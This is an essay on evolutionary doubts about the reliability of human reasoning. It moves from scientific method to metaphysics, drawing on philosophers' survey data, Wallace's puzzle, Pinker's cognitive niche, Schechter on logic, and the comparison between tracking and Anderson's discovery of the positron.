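Bootstrapping and the indirect bridge have more in common than Vlerick and Broadbent's criticism suggests. On both accounts, scientists start from perception and everyday reasoning, and selection does not directly support their theories. Neither account would convince someone who doubted every human faculty. But for Wilkins and Griffiths, a method is trustworthy if it stands up to ordinary scrutiny, while for Vlerick and Broadbent it must have a record that could have shown it to be unreliable.

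A new method has no track record, so the first people to use it need another reason to trust it. The indirect bridge can supply one, as it does for the blind trial. Methods that have long been in use can go beyond what common sense would approve. Physicists trust quantum mechanics because its predictions have succeeded, even though many of them cannot picture what it describes.

| Scientific claim | Support from common-sense scrutiny | Support from independent checks |
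|---|---|---|
| This sample weighs 12 grams | Strong, since anyone can see how a balance works | Strong, from other balances |
| This drug lowers blood pressure | Good, if people understand why the trial was fair | Good, if other groups get the same result |
| Matter consists of molecules | Weak, beyond the reading of the instruments | Strong, since very different methods agree |
| Living species share common ancestors | Moderate, from visible resemblances and selective breeding | Strong, since DNA, fossils and anatomy agree |
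| Quantum mechanics correctly describes what particles are | Very weak | Strong for its predictions, disputed for its picture of the world |

The evidence for molecules and common ancestry shows that scientists can be reliable about things far outside their ancestors' experience. The restricted argument's criticism of naturalism therefore does not apply to the theory of evolution. Support is much weaker where rival theories make the same predictions, and scientists cannot use everyday good sense or a long record of success to determine which rival is true.

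## The view that evolution leaves philosophy and metaphysics without support

Chemists can find out from experiments when they are wrong about molecules, even though human minds did not evolve to think about them. Metaphysicians ask whether numbers exist, or whether a statue is the same thing as the clay in it. Being right about such questions did not help our ancestors survive or reproduce, and no experiment can test the answers. Some philosophers conclude that we have no good reason to trust anyone's answers.

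### Errors that nothing corrects

In *Every Thing Must Go*, Ladyman, Ross and Spurrett (2007) call for an end to most current metaphysics. They begin their first chapter, *In Defense of Scientism*, by arguing that our ancestors' reproductive success did not depend on working out how things are on very large or very small scales, or far from their "ancestral stomping grounds". They add that physicists have found the universe very strange compared with the picture we inherited. A philosopher who accepts a theory because it seems intuitively right is therefore relying on an ability that selection never favoured for its accuracy on such matters, and that did badly when physicists could check it.

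Our ancestors seem to have faced no penalty for errors in metaphysics, and no experiments seem to test metaphysical theories. The case against metaphysics needs both points. The first alone would also discredit astronomy, as the example of the Andromeda galaxy showed, and the second alone would discredit our sense of how far away a branch is, which most people trust without ever measuring.

The claim that metaphysical beliefs fail to track the truth is hard to assess because many metaphysical claims, like those of mathematics, are necessarily true if they are true at all. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to ask whether our beliefs would differ if the facts did. Koons (2018), in *The General Argument from Intuition*, reports that David Lewis saw no need to explain why such beliefs are reliable, for roughly this reason. Koons answers that we mainly judge the reliability of methods,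 not single beliefs. Although 7 × 8 could not have been anything but 56, we can still ask whether a child's way of multiplying usually gives the right answer. We can ask the same about a metaphysician's way of choosing between theories.

Evolution may support a little metaphysics. People generally assume that there is a world outside their minds and that things continue to exist when nobody is looking. If these assumptions are inborn, they were probably useful, and the simplest explanation of their usefulness is that they are roughly true. This reasoning supports an inherited idea only as a first approximation, since false ideas can be useful too. It does not support elaborate theories, such as the theory that past and future events are as real as present ones, because nobody is born believing them. Doubt about metaphysics is most plausible when it concerns such theories.

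### Metaphysical beliefs and social agreement

Wilkins says that a religious belief increases fitness only when other people share it, and that people, not gods, are "the environment for social beliefs". This suggests that if the facts do not influence metaphysical beliefs, other people do.

If he is right, selection may have made people good at detecting what their neighbours believe, and agreement about metaphysics would then be weak evidence of truth. Suppose all 1,000 inhabitants of a valley believe the river has a spirit. Their agreement would need explaining if each had reached this belief independently, but if nearly all of them adopted it from their parents and neighbours, their agreement deserves little more weight than the opinion of the person who first thought of it.

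Brandon, the commenter who raised the case of the Great God Jabango, objected that this account covers too much. Believing that Hume lived in the eighteenth century, or that a certain chess piece is a bishop, also has no survival value beyond its social value. Wilkins replied that he was not calling all social beliefs metaphysical. He meant that metaphysical beliefs are really beliefs about what other people think, and he called metaphysics "a language game". His argument doesn't support a claim this strong. A person who believes that numbers exist has a belief about numbers, even if she holds it only to please her teachers. Wilkins needs to claim only that social approval explains why metaphysical beliefs spread. Beliefs about Hume can also spread through approval, but historians can check them against letters and parish registers.

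The account fits religious communities better than modern philosophy departments, where people can build careers on rejecting what their colleagues believe. That freedom does not ensure that true views prevail, because colleagues reward originality and skill in argument, which philosophers on either side of a dispute can have.

### Theories with too few constraints

Philosophers reject some metaphysical theories, so they must have standards for judging them. In *Keep the chickens cooped*, Bryant examines whether these standards are good enough. She uses the term "free range metaphysics" for work in which science plays only a minimal role, and finds that the main constraints on it are demands that a theory be consistent, simple, intuitively plausible and able to explain things. She argues that these demands exclude too little and that meeting them gives us little reason to believe a theory,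 though she does not want philosophers to abandon them.

Bryant's example is the theory that the world contains one apple and nothing else. It is consistent and extremely simple, and anyone can see that it is false. The demand for intuitive plausibility rules it out, but Bryant asks why intuition should count as evidence on harder questions. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson observes that a car with a new windshield wiper is still the same car, and she uses such everyday judgements to reject theories on which artefacts cannot survive the replacement of a part. Bryant lists possible sources of such judgements, including our concepts, culture, emotions and experience of medium-sized objects. None of them seems likely to carry information about the deep structure of reality. She also cites experiments in which people's philosophical intuitions varied with the wording of a question or the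 order of the cases.

She considers the objection that people have no special mental system for scientific intuition either. She replies that scientific theories usually rest on evidence rather than on such intuitions. People gather that evidence by looking, handling and intervening, and they do have evolved systems for those activities.

Bryant's other main evidence is the record of past intuitions. Ladyman and colleagues say that metaphysicians once confidently declared that physical space must be Euclidean, that every event must have a determining cause and that time must be absolute. Bryant adds that most people are astonished to hear that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are glasses of water in the oceans. She concludes that intuition about the nature of the world is systematically unreliable.

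The record of failed intuitions is less damaging than she suggests. The astonishment about molecules shows only that people are bad at imagining very large numbers. The other examples concern space, time and causation, which physicists were able to investigate. Those failures are evidence about the identity of cars only if the same ability produces both kinds of judgement. Assuming that it does would be a version of the domain-switching that Vlerick and Broadbent criticise, except that it extends distrust rather than trust from one domain to another. People also remember the intuitions that science overturned better than those it left alone. The record does show that intelligent people can feel certain of a false intuition, so certainty alone does not show that an intuition is true.

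### The claim that some answers are out of reach

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which human beings can never solve. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the relation between mind and brain is a mystery in this sense. He thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that human beings cannot understand, much as a dog cannot understand electrons. We understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and McGinn thinks we cannot understand in this way how consciousness results from the parts of the brain.

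Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses understanding a theory, in the sense of finding it intuitive, with understanding part of the world, in the sense of having a true account of it. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, is intuitive but false. According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can picture, yet physicists use the theory's equations to describe particles accurately. McGinn's evidence is that every account of how the brain produces consciousness leaves us baffled. Vlerick and Boudry argue that this shows at most that the true theory would not make intuitive sense to us, and that scientists might still find it. They claim only that McGinn's argument fails to establish a limit to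 human knowledge, not that there is no such limit.

Boudry (2023) adds that people extend their minds with tools and techniques, which they can combine in ever new ways. Boudry therefore asks anyone who believes in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination of these would bring us closer to a solution. Hardly anyone could meet this standard, but it is fair, because a claim about what people can never do covers every such combination.

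The evolutionary doubt about metaphysics does not depend on McGinn's claim. Someone with this doubt can accept that the true theory of consciousness has already been written down, and object only that nobody can tell which theory it is. Vlerick and Boudry's reply does little to answer this objection. Physicists can trust a theory that makes no intuitive sense to them because it passes tests, but a metaphysician would have little reason to believe a theory that made no intuitive sense and was not tested.

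### What philosophers disagree about

Disagreement provides evidence about reliability that does not depend on any account of evolution. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey conducted in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 6,112 had regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain or the United States. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Each respondent received 40 main questions and 10 chosen at random from another 60, and could also answer the rest. They could accept an answer or lean towards it, endorse more than one, or write in their own.

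The percentages below combine those who accepted an answer with those who leaned towards it. They exclude people who skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it.

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No 41.9%, yes 38.4% | 19.7% |
| Is there an objective difference between past, present and future? | No 38.2%, yes 27.2% | 36.2% |
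| Is time travel metaphysically possible? | Yes 42.3%, no 41.0% | 16.7% |
| When do several objects make up a further object? | Sometimes 35.0%, always 27.4%, never 8.2% | 30.1% |
| Would you survive a teletransporter that rebuilt you from new matter? | No 40.1%, yes 35.2% | 24.8% |

These figures limit how reliable the respondents can be on average. If the answers to a question are incompatible, at most one of them is true, so the share of people who are right cannot exceed the share who chose the most popular answer. If four incompatible answers are equally popular, at most a quarter of respondents are right. For the five questions in the table, the average share who are right is at most

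(41.9 + 38.2 + 42.3 + 35.0 + 40.1) / 5 = 39.5%.

This limit holds even if everyone who answered "other" had the same correct answer in mind, because "other" was never the most popular choice. The true figure is probably lower, since respondents would reach the limit only if the most popular answer to every question were correct.

The limit applies to the average, so a minority could still be right about nearly everything. But anyone who thinks she belongs to that minority needs a reason for thinking so that her equally confident opponents do not have.

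Bourget and Chalmers also looked for questions with several familiar answers, which probably made the survey harder than a random sample of philosophical questions. Respondents largely agree on some matters. Nearly 80% believe in an external world that we can know about, and 72.4% accept scientific realism. Agreement does not limit how reliable respondents can be, as disagreement does, but it does not show that they are reliable either, since people can share a mistake.

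Some results that look settled are still disputed. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person's justified true belief does not seem to be knowledge, as when it is true only by luck. Koons says that Gettier showed the bankruptcy of defining knowledge as justified true belief. Yet 23.6% of those who answered Bourget and Chalmers's question about the definition of knowledge accept or lean towards that definition.

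Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part in both 2009 and 2020. For most answers, relative popularity shifted by less than two percentage points, which they take to support the impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But this is a net figure, so it would also be small if many people had changed their minds in opposite directions, which would be little sign of progress towards an agreed answer. The respondents are more hopeful about progress. Only 3.8% say that philosophy makes none, while 41.7% say that it makes a lot. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the survey as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

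On the evolutionary view, able people who have studied a question for decades remain divided because nothing penalises those who are wrong. The view also extends the doubt raised by the survey to answers on which philosophers agree. This is harder to support, because the survey provides evidence of error only where philosophers disagree.

### Whether metaphysicians reason as scientists do

Metaphysicians can reply with Kyriacou's point that philosophers and scientists use broadly the same method. *Metaphysics Within Science* (2016) argues against Ladyman and Ross that successful scientific research presupposes metaphysics, and that the two fields share basic standards for a good theory. If simplicity and explanatory power are signs of truth in physics, it seems arbitrary to ignore them in metaphysics.

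Bryant answers that explanations are too easy to find. An evil demon who controlled our minds would explain all our experiences. We reject this explanation because it is implausible given everything else we know, but that knowledge gives little guidance about whether many metaphysical theories are plausible. Bryant argues that we then fall back on intuition, whose reliability was in question.

Scientists also have to judge which theories are plausible before the evidence is complete. Koons argues that no amount of data could narrow down the possible laws of nature unless scientists started with a reliable preference for simple and elegant ones. The physicist Steven Weinberg has suggested that scientists acquire this preference through experience with nature, but Koons objects that people must already be disposed to learn the right lessons from it. Koons may be right, but physicists have at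 least had that experience, and they can learn from a failed prediction that they were looking for the wrong kind of simplicity.

Metaphysicians get few such lessons. Karen Bennett, whom Bryant quotes, compares some of their debates to riding a see-saw, because a theory with fewer objects tends to need more properties. No one has learned from experience which kind of simplicity is more likely to lead to the truth. Physics has similar disputes where rival accounts make the same predictions. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, philosophers were divided among at least four interpretations of quantum mechanics, none of which attracted more than 22%. Metaphysicians may well use the same form of inference as scientists, but it is much less reliable where nothing has corrected their sense of what makes a good explanation.

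The reply does succeed where a metaphysical theory conflicts with a scientific one. Ladyman and colleagues propose to take a new metaphysical claim seriously only if it would help show how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one from fundamental physics, explain more together than separately. In a review of their book *Every Thing Must Go* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cian Dorr points out that this rule seems to exclude good arguments. Presentism, the view that only the present exists, requires an absolute fact about which distant events are happening now. Relativity theory gives strong grounds for denying that there is any such fact, and so for rejecting presentism. This argument uses only one scientific hypothesis, but it is a good example of how physics can correct metaphysics.

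Dorr's second example uses no science. A sculptor made a statue this morning from clay that had existed for a long time. The statue is therefore younger than the clay, so they are two objects in the same place. Dorr remarks that the evolutionary doubt has little force against such mundane premises. But "the sculptor made a statue this morning" has a practical and a theoretical reading, like "there is a tree in front of me". It may mean only that the clay took on a new shape this morning, which anyone in the studio could have seen. The argument works only if it means that a new object began to exist, and watching the sculptor would not settle that. In the survey, 41.8% said that the statue and the clay are two things and 30.1% said that they are one.

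Dorr also denies that metaphysicians rely on a special method called intuition. He says that when they write "intuitively, P", they usually mean that they accept P and will not argue for it, and that every writer must accept some premises without argument. He is probably right about how they use the word. The doubt then applies to the premises, because a metaphysician who asserts P without mentioning intuition still needs to explain why she is likely to be right.

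### Applying the doubt to itself

The claim that metaphysics lacks support is itself philosophical, like the premises of the restricted argument, so it is open to the doubt it raises. Ladyman and colleagues' rule also fails its own test, because it does not help any two hypotheses in physics explain more together. They could say it is a rule for inquiry and not a claim about what exists, but it would still be philosophy.

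Defenders of the view can avoid this result by giving up the idea that all philosophical claims are equally doubtful. Much of their case consists of facts people can check, such as how many philosophers hold incompatible views or what Kant wrote about geometry. The step from these facts to distrust relies on the principle that people rarely correct errors they cannot detect, which is partly a generalisation from experience. For example, an archer who practises in the dark and never learns where her arrows land is unlikely to improve, and a coach could confirm this by comparing archers who see the target with archers who don't.

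The claim that someone in this position ought to suspend judgement is still a philosophical one. In the survey, 70.2% of respondents think that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, which is a reason to be modest about that claim too. A metaphysician might therefore accept everything about feedback and disagreement and still think it rational to hold her view. The facts about feedback count more clearly against high confidence in such views than against holding them at all.

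### Trusting intuition and rejecting naturalism

In the restricted argument, this doubt undermines belief in naturalism. Koons goes further and argues that naturalism is false. If it were true, he says, our faculties would come from unguided selection, which would leave no connection between our intuitions and the facts they are about. He adds that knowledge requires such a connection and that we have intuitive knowledge, for example of arithmetic and logic.

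Koons argues that true intuitions are not enough for knowledge. He imagines that aliens interfere with evolution on a million planets. The inhabitants of one planet get true intuitions by chance, while those on the other planets survive and reproduce just as well. He says the lucky species still lacks knowledge, because its members' intuitions have no real connection with the truths they happen to match.

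Koons and the critics of metaphysics can agree that unguided evolution would leave some intuitions without support. They disagree about what to give up. Let N be naturalism and K the claim that people have intuitive knowledge in some area. If N rules out K, then nobody can consistently give N a probability higher than

1 − P(K).

The argument is only as strong as our confidence in the intuitions it starts from. Someone who is 99% sure that we know by intuition that every number has a successor can give naturalism a probability of at most 1%. Someone who is only 60% sure that we know by intuition when several objects make up a further one can give it up to 40%.

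Koons's examples, which include the infinite sequence of numbers, moral and epistemic norms, the preference for simple laws of nature, and the persistence of material objects, differ greatly in this respect. Almost everyone who understands the question agrees that every number has a successor. But philosophers disagree about the statue and the teletransporter, so it is hard to be confident that they know the answers by intuition. A critic of metaphysics can give up those intuitions without losing much. For arithmetic, the doubtful step is the claim that naturalism rules out knowledge. That claim depends on whether abilities that helped our ancestors also work on abstract subjects. Koons says that nobody needs the principles of number theory to count the lions in a clearing, but people may still have reached those principles by building on the ability to count.

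Koons also sets a high standard for knowledge. In his example, one engineer uses an approximation that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Another uses a method that cannot fail when she applies it correctly, but she misapplies it 25% of the time. Koons says the second engineer knows the answer 75% of the time and the first never does, although selection would often favor the first. Eyes also work by approximation, so by this standard much of what people learn by sight would not count as knowledge either. A naturalist can reasonably ask for a standard that eyesight meets.

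Like Plantinga, Koons expects people to be more reliable if God made them, at least in unhurried inquiry, discussion and contemplation. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers, who spend much of their lives in similar conditions. Around half of the respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods, while 29.0% rejected it.

### Everyday and remote possibilities

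People seem to know many things about what could have happened. In his 1998 essay "Modal Epistemology", the philosopher Peter van Inwagen distinguishes everyday judgements of possibility from remote ones. We know that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it is, but he does not think we have any comparable way of knowing whether there could be a perfect being. Some arguments for God's existence start from the premise that there could be one. He compares our sense of possibility to judging distances by eye, which works well across a field but is useless for the distance to the Moon.

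Evolution gives a reason to expect this difference. Koons discusses a proposal by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who traces knowledge of possibility to the ability to work out what would happen if things were different. Someone who can tell that a bridge might fall if its builders used inferior materials also knows that such a bridge could fall. Nenad Miščević makes a similar point about powers and tendencies, arguing that people need to know what things can do and cannot know this without some grasp of the logic of possibility. Koons grants that these accounts give some reason to think such judgements are reliable, but he denies that they help with his other examples.

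Some philosophical beliefs may therefore have support while others do not. A philosopher who argues that a driver could have stopped in time, and so is to blame for an accident, uses the same ability as the bridge builder. Other philosophical arguments rely on possibilities far removed from anything people deal with. For example, some philosophers argue that the mind is not physical because there could be "zombies", creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. In the survey, 24.4% of respondents thought zombies metaphysically possible, 36.5% conceivable but not possible, and 16.4% inconceivable.

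There is no sharp line between everyday questions about what is possible, like the one about the bridge, and remote ones, like whether there could be zombies. Whether iron could be transparent is far from everyday life, but physicists know a good deal about why metals block light, so they can extend ordinary judgement with evidence. Similarly, astronomers could not judge the distance to the Moon by eye, but they found it by measuring angles. Nobody has found a comparable way to check whether there could be zombies.

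## Whether abstract thought uses the same abilities that selection tested

A philosopher who asks whether there could be zombies thinks with a brain that selection shaped for finding food and avoiding danger. If she uses the same abilities for philosophy as for those tasks, some of their reliability may carry over, but if she uses different abilities, her ancestors' survival is no evidence of how well those work.

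The difference can be large. Suppose that people are right about practical matters 95% of the time, and let s be the probability that thinking about some theoretical subject uses the same abilities equally well. If it doesn't, suppose that people do no better than chance on questions with two possible answers. The probability that they are right about such a question is then

0.95s + 0.5(1 − s).

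This comes to 0.86 if s is 0.8, but only 0.59 if s is 0.2.

People who argue that s is high often treat three claims as one: that we can think about a subject, that we think about it reliably, and that evolution explains why we are reliable. Astrologers can think in detail about how the planets supposedly affect our lives, but they are not reliable. Chemists are reliable about molecules, but partly because of their instruments and institutions rather than their genes.

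### Wallace's puzzle

The British naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that selection can develop an ability only as far as an animal needs it to survive. He thought that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for hunting and gathering, yet the people he called savages had brains nearly as large as those of Europeans. He put the average brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilised" people in the proportion 10 to 26 to 32. He found it especially hard to see how selection could have favoured ideas of eternity and infinity, or the abstract notions of form and number that make geometry and arithmetic possible. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had guided that of the dray horse.

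Some of his evidence was poor. He treated skull volume as a measure of intellect, and he believed that hunter-gatherers needed few abilities beyond those of many animals. But the puzzle does not depend on these claims. Children from any society can learn algebra, although for nearly all of human history nobody used it.

Wallace accepted that mathematicians reach the truth and asked how people became able to think about such subjects at all. Most of the early replies dealt with that question too. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright, in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), suggested that the abilities Wallace considered superfluous come with useful ones, above all with language. To use a word as a sign, a person has to turn her attention back from the thing to the word that suggests it. Wright thought that even a little of this might take more brain power than anything else people do,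 and that abstract reasoning goes only a step further. On his view, a philosopher has the same basic abilities as a hunter but uses them more persistently.

Wright compared these hidden abilities to suction. Many animals feed by suction, which also works in a pump, but nobody would say that nature gave them suction in preparation for the pump. The comparison is a good answer to Wallace, but suction has a limit that Wright did not mention. A simple suction pump cannot raise water more than about ten metres, because air pressure cannot support a taller column. Feeding animals never come near this limit, so nobody could discover it by watching them feed. Similarly, an ability that works well in conversation could fail when people apply it to infinity.

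Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and prominent defender of Darwin, denied in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871) that hunter-gatherers had larger brains than they needed. He quoted Wallace's description of hunters who knew every hill and stream for perhaps a hundred miles around. He added that porpoises also have large brains, and that nobody thinks these are preparation for the abilities of future porpoises. Huxley also described how selection could favour arithmetic. Someone who counts a little better than others gets the most yams when bartering and best estimates an enemy's numbers. Huxley's account explains more than Wright's reply does, because miscounting enemies can be fatal. Selection could therefore have favoured counting correctly, at least up to the size of a war party.

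### Nagel's argument

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that evolution gives us no reason to trust our capacity for cosmology or subatomic theory, since selection could support our judgement only within a limited and familiar range. He asks whether the mental ability needed to make a stone axe automatically includes the ability to take every step from there to the hydrogen bomb.

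The blog post *Nagel on Evolution* (2009) quotes a further argument from the book. Nagel says that the range of possible genetic variations results from the natural order, and that selection only picks from this range. He concludes that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why minds that form increasingly objective ideas of reality are possible, because it "doesn't explain possibilities at all, but only selection among them".

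Nagel and Plantinga start from similar claims about what selection would produce. Plantinga concludes that the naturalist should stop trusting her faculties, while Nagel continues to trust his and concludes that the evolutionary explanation is incomplete. As an atheist, Nagel does not appeal to God to complete it. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he says that theism's explanation of our capacities is not substantial enough and that naturalism's is not "sufficiently reassuring". He hopes for a broader conception of nature that would account for reason.

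The point about possibilities is true, but it applies to wings too. Selection explains why birds have wings, while physics explains how a wing can hold up a bird. Wright had already remarked that natural selection works within laws it did not create, such as the law that makes unsupported stones fall. Nagel could answer that physicists understand flight, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how a brain can grasp an objective truth. But that gap, if it is one, affects thought about tigers as much as thought about galaxies, so it gives no special reason to find cosmology mysterious.

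Nagel's claim about trust is stronger. We cannot tell from our ancestors' survival whether cosmologists are right. We have other reasons to trust them, though, such as their successful predictions. Nagel is also right that selection alone cannot explain why cosmologists are reliable. But the full explanation may need only selection and the history of how people learned to check their ideas, provided that our inherited abilities were good enough for that learning to begin.

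### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that abstract thought uses the same abilities that selection tested. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans overcome these defences by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. Hunters can invent, test and improve a trap within their own lifetimes, while their prey can evolve a new defence only over many generations.

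Pinker's best evidence is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They light the crust of old termite nests at the entrance, because it burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and find the other entrances by watching where the smoke comes out. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without reaching the burrow, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it into the burrow as far as it would go, and twirled it while his companions listened at the ground for the knot. He broke off the vine at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the surface along the line of the burrow. The others dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo.

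These hunters reasoned about something they could not see, using a method that one of them seems to have improvised, and they learned within minutes whether they were right. Such skill takes a long time to acquire. Pinker cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18 and produce the most at 32. Wallace was therefore wrong about how much intelligence this way of life requires. The hunt is also evidence that such reasoning is reliable, but only when it concerns hidden things that people can dig up.

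Pinker uses what he calls metaphorical abstraction to explain how an ability to reason about things like armadillos could extend to science. People say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred, that a light went from green to red and that a meeting went from three to four. Pinker argues that these are not just fixed phrases, since children invent similar ones, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", and since in experiments, simple reasoning about space interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. A thing that moves from X to Y is now at Y and was not there before, just as a thing that Michael gives to Lisa is now hers and was not hers before. A mind that can reason about place and force can thus reason about the value of a variable and about abstract causes, which Pinker considers the basic elements of scientific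 thinking.

This is a plausible account of how people can think about abstract subjects, but a metaphor is reliable only where the two subjects share the same logic. In one of Pinker's examples, we speak of getting ideas across to a listener as though they were objects in a container. But as he says elsewhere in the paper, if I give you a fish, I no longer have it, whereas if I teach you to fish, I still know how. Everyone notices this difference, because teachers still remember what they have taught. Speaking of time as passing makes it seem natural to ask how fast it passes, but philosophers disagree about whether that question makes sense, and no one's experience has settled the matter.

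Pinker admits that people do not readily reason abstractly. In most times and places, he says, exact arithmetic has consisted of "one", "two" and "many". On his account, people developed modern science by learning to put old abilities to new uses, so how easily we think about a subject is a poor guide to how well we think about it.

Brigham holds that practice can extend evolved abilities to subjects that never mattered to survival, and draws on the philosopher Robert McCauley's distinction between two kinds of thinking that feel natural. One kind, such as recognising faces, develops as people grow up, while the other comes with practice, as when an experienced chess player sees at a glance that a move is bad.

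But practice can make thinking fluent without making it accurate. An astrologer with thirty years' experience can interpret a birth chart as quickly as a chess master judges a position. The chess master has lost games through bad judgement, but the astrologer rarely learns that a reading was wrong, because something in the client's life usually fits it. Brigham's argument shows that evolved abilities can become reliable in new areas, but this depends on whether practice reveals mistakes.

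### Applying number to physical objects

According to Vlerick and Broadbent, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke describe one such new use, called mapping across domains, in which people overcome their inborn ideas about one subject by applying principles from another. Inborn expectations about objects include cohesion (an object holds together), continuity (it moves along an unbroken path) and contact (it affects another object only by touching it). The inborn sense of number has different principles, such as one-to-one correspondence, which we use to check that each guest has a plate. When scientists measure objects, they begin to apply the principles of number to them.

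Newton's law of gravity shows how far this can take people from their first expectations. It gives the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. Nothing in the formula requires the masses to touch. Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space with nothing in between, but he could still calculate the orbits of the planets.

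But applying numbers to objects does not guarantee a true conclusion. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were six planets, the number then known. He proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit one inside another between the planets' orbits. The predicted distances roughly matched the observed ones, but the idea was wrong. A few years later he applied mathematics to the orbit of Mars and found that a circular orbit disagreed with the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler abandoned the circle and eventually discovered that the orbit is an ellipse.

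Kepler applied mathematics to the planets with great skill both in his theory of the solids and in his work on Mars. The work on Mars succeeded because Brahe's observations were precise enough to expose a small error, whereas the theory of the solids only had to match a few distances approximately. He republished that theory in 1621, long after he had given up circular orbits.

Evolution can explain part of this success, since it probably gave people both a sense of number and their expectations about objects. Vlerick and Broadbent suggest that it also gave them the ability to set such expectations aside. They cite the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that the environment of early humans was remarkably unstable. People who had to find food and avoid predators in changing surroundings would have gained more from investigating those surroundings than from relying on fixed ideas. This is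 a better reason than Pinker's metaphors to expect reliability in new areas, because selection would have tested the ability on many subjects instead of one. But Vlerick and Broadbent call their account tentative, and it covers only environments where mistakes about food or danger did harm.

### Why selection might favour general logic

Deductive reasoning, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, is the ability most likely to carry over to abstract thought. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* (2013), the philosopher Joshua Schechter argues that selection could have favoured reasoning that applies to any subject, not just separate rules for each topic.

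General rules of inference have advantages over rules that each cover one topic. If people needed ten kinds of inference on 50 topics, selection would have to produce 500 topic-specific rules but only ten general ones. Practical problems also mix topics. A hunter may know that if the river has risen, the herd will have crossed upstream. When she sees that the river has risen, she could not draw the conclusion about the herd using a rule that covered only rivers or only animals. General rules would also have helped people who moved to a new region and met plants and dangers for which they had inherited no special rules.

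Some experiments suggest that people's logic is less general than this. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people leave out the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and each card shows either a customer's drink or a customer's age. Most people then see that they must check what the underage customer is drinking.

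The two problems have the same logical form, so people using a purely general ability should solve both equally well. Some evolutionary psychologists infer that selection gave people a special ability to catch those who break social rules. But people can understand the answer to the card problem once someone explains it, which would be surprising if they could reason only about rule-breakers. The results are consistent with people having a general ability that they use unevenly without training.

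If Schechter is right, evolution explains both why we can reason deductively about abstract subjects and why we do it reliably. The other replies explain less, but this explanation covers only the steps of an argument, not its premises. It is valid to argue that the statue and the clay are two things because they differ in age, and also valid to argue that they are one thing because two material objects cannot fill exactly the same place at once. Since the conclusions conflict, at least one argument has a false premise. For deductive steps, s may be close to 1, but metaphysicians mostly disagree about premises.

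### Animal prints and particle tracks

Scientists also need to choose between possible explanations, which they cannot do by deduction alone. Huxley claimed that hunters already make such choices. He wrote that the observation and reasoning a hunter uses every time he tracks game "would assure some reputation to a man of science" if applied to other matters.

In *The Art of Tracking* (1990), Louis Liebenberg draws on his work with hunters in the Kalahari to suggest that science began with the kind of reasoning trackers use. Prints are often faint or missing, so a tracker has to form a hypothesis about what the animal is doing and where it is going, then look for signs where she would expect them if the hypothesis were true. The philosopher Peter Carruthers used the tracking evidence to argue that hunter-gatherers and scientists reason in basically the same way. Vlerick and Broadbent report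 that he thinks people in hunter-gatherer and scientific societies judge ideas by the same standards.

Physicists can also work from tracks. In 1932 the American physicist Carl Anderson was photographing cosmic rays in a cloud chamber, where a charged particle leaves a line of tiny droplets. A magnet bent the paths of positive and negative particles in opposite directions. But a positive particle moving up leaves the same curve as a negative one moving down, so Anderson needed to know which way his particles were going. He put a lead plate across the chamber to slow them. Slower particles curve more tightly, so a particle's path was more tightly curved on the side where it had left the plate. One photograph showed a particle that must have been positive. The only positive particle that physicists then recognised as a basic constituent of matter was the proton, but a proton whose path curved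 that much would have stopped much sooner. Anderson concluded that he had found a positive particle with a mass close to the electron's, now called the positron.

| Step | Hunter | Anderson | What can reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a mark left by something out of sight | Prints in sand | A line of droplets | Both can look again |
| Work out which way it was going | The shape of the print | The tighter curve beyond the plate | The hunter finds the next print, while Anderson relied on what physicists knew about moving charges |
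| Rule out other causes | Too small for an eland | Too long a track for a proton | The hunter has watched both animals make prints, while Anderson relied on earlier measurements |
| Predict further marks | Prints at the waterhole | Similar tracks in other photographs | The hunter finds out in hours, while physicists took months |
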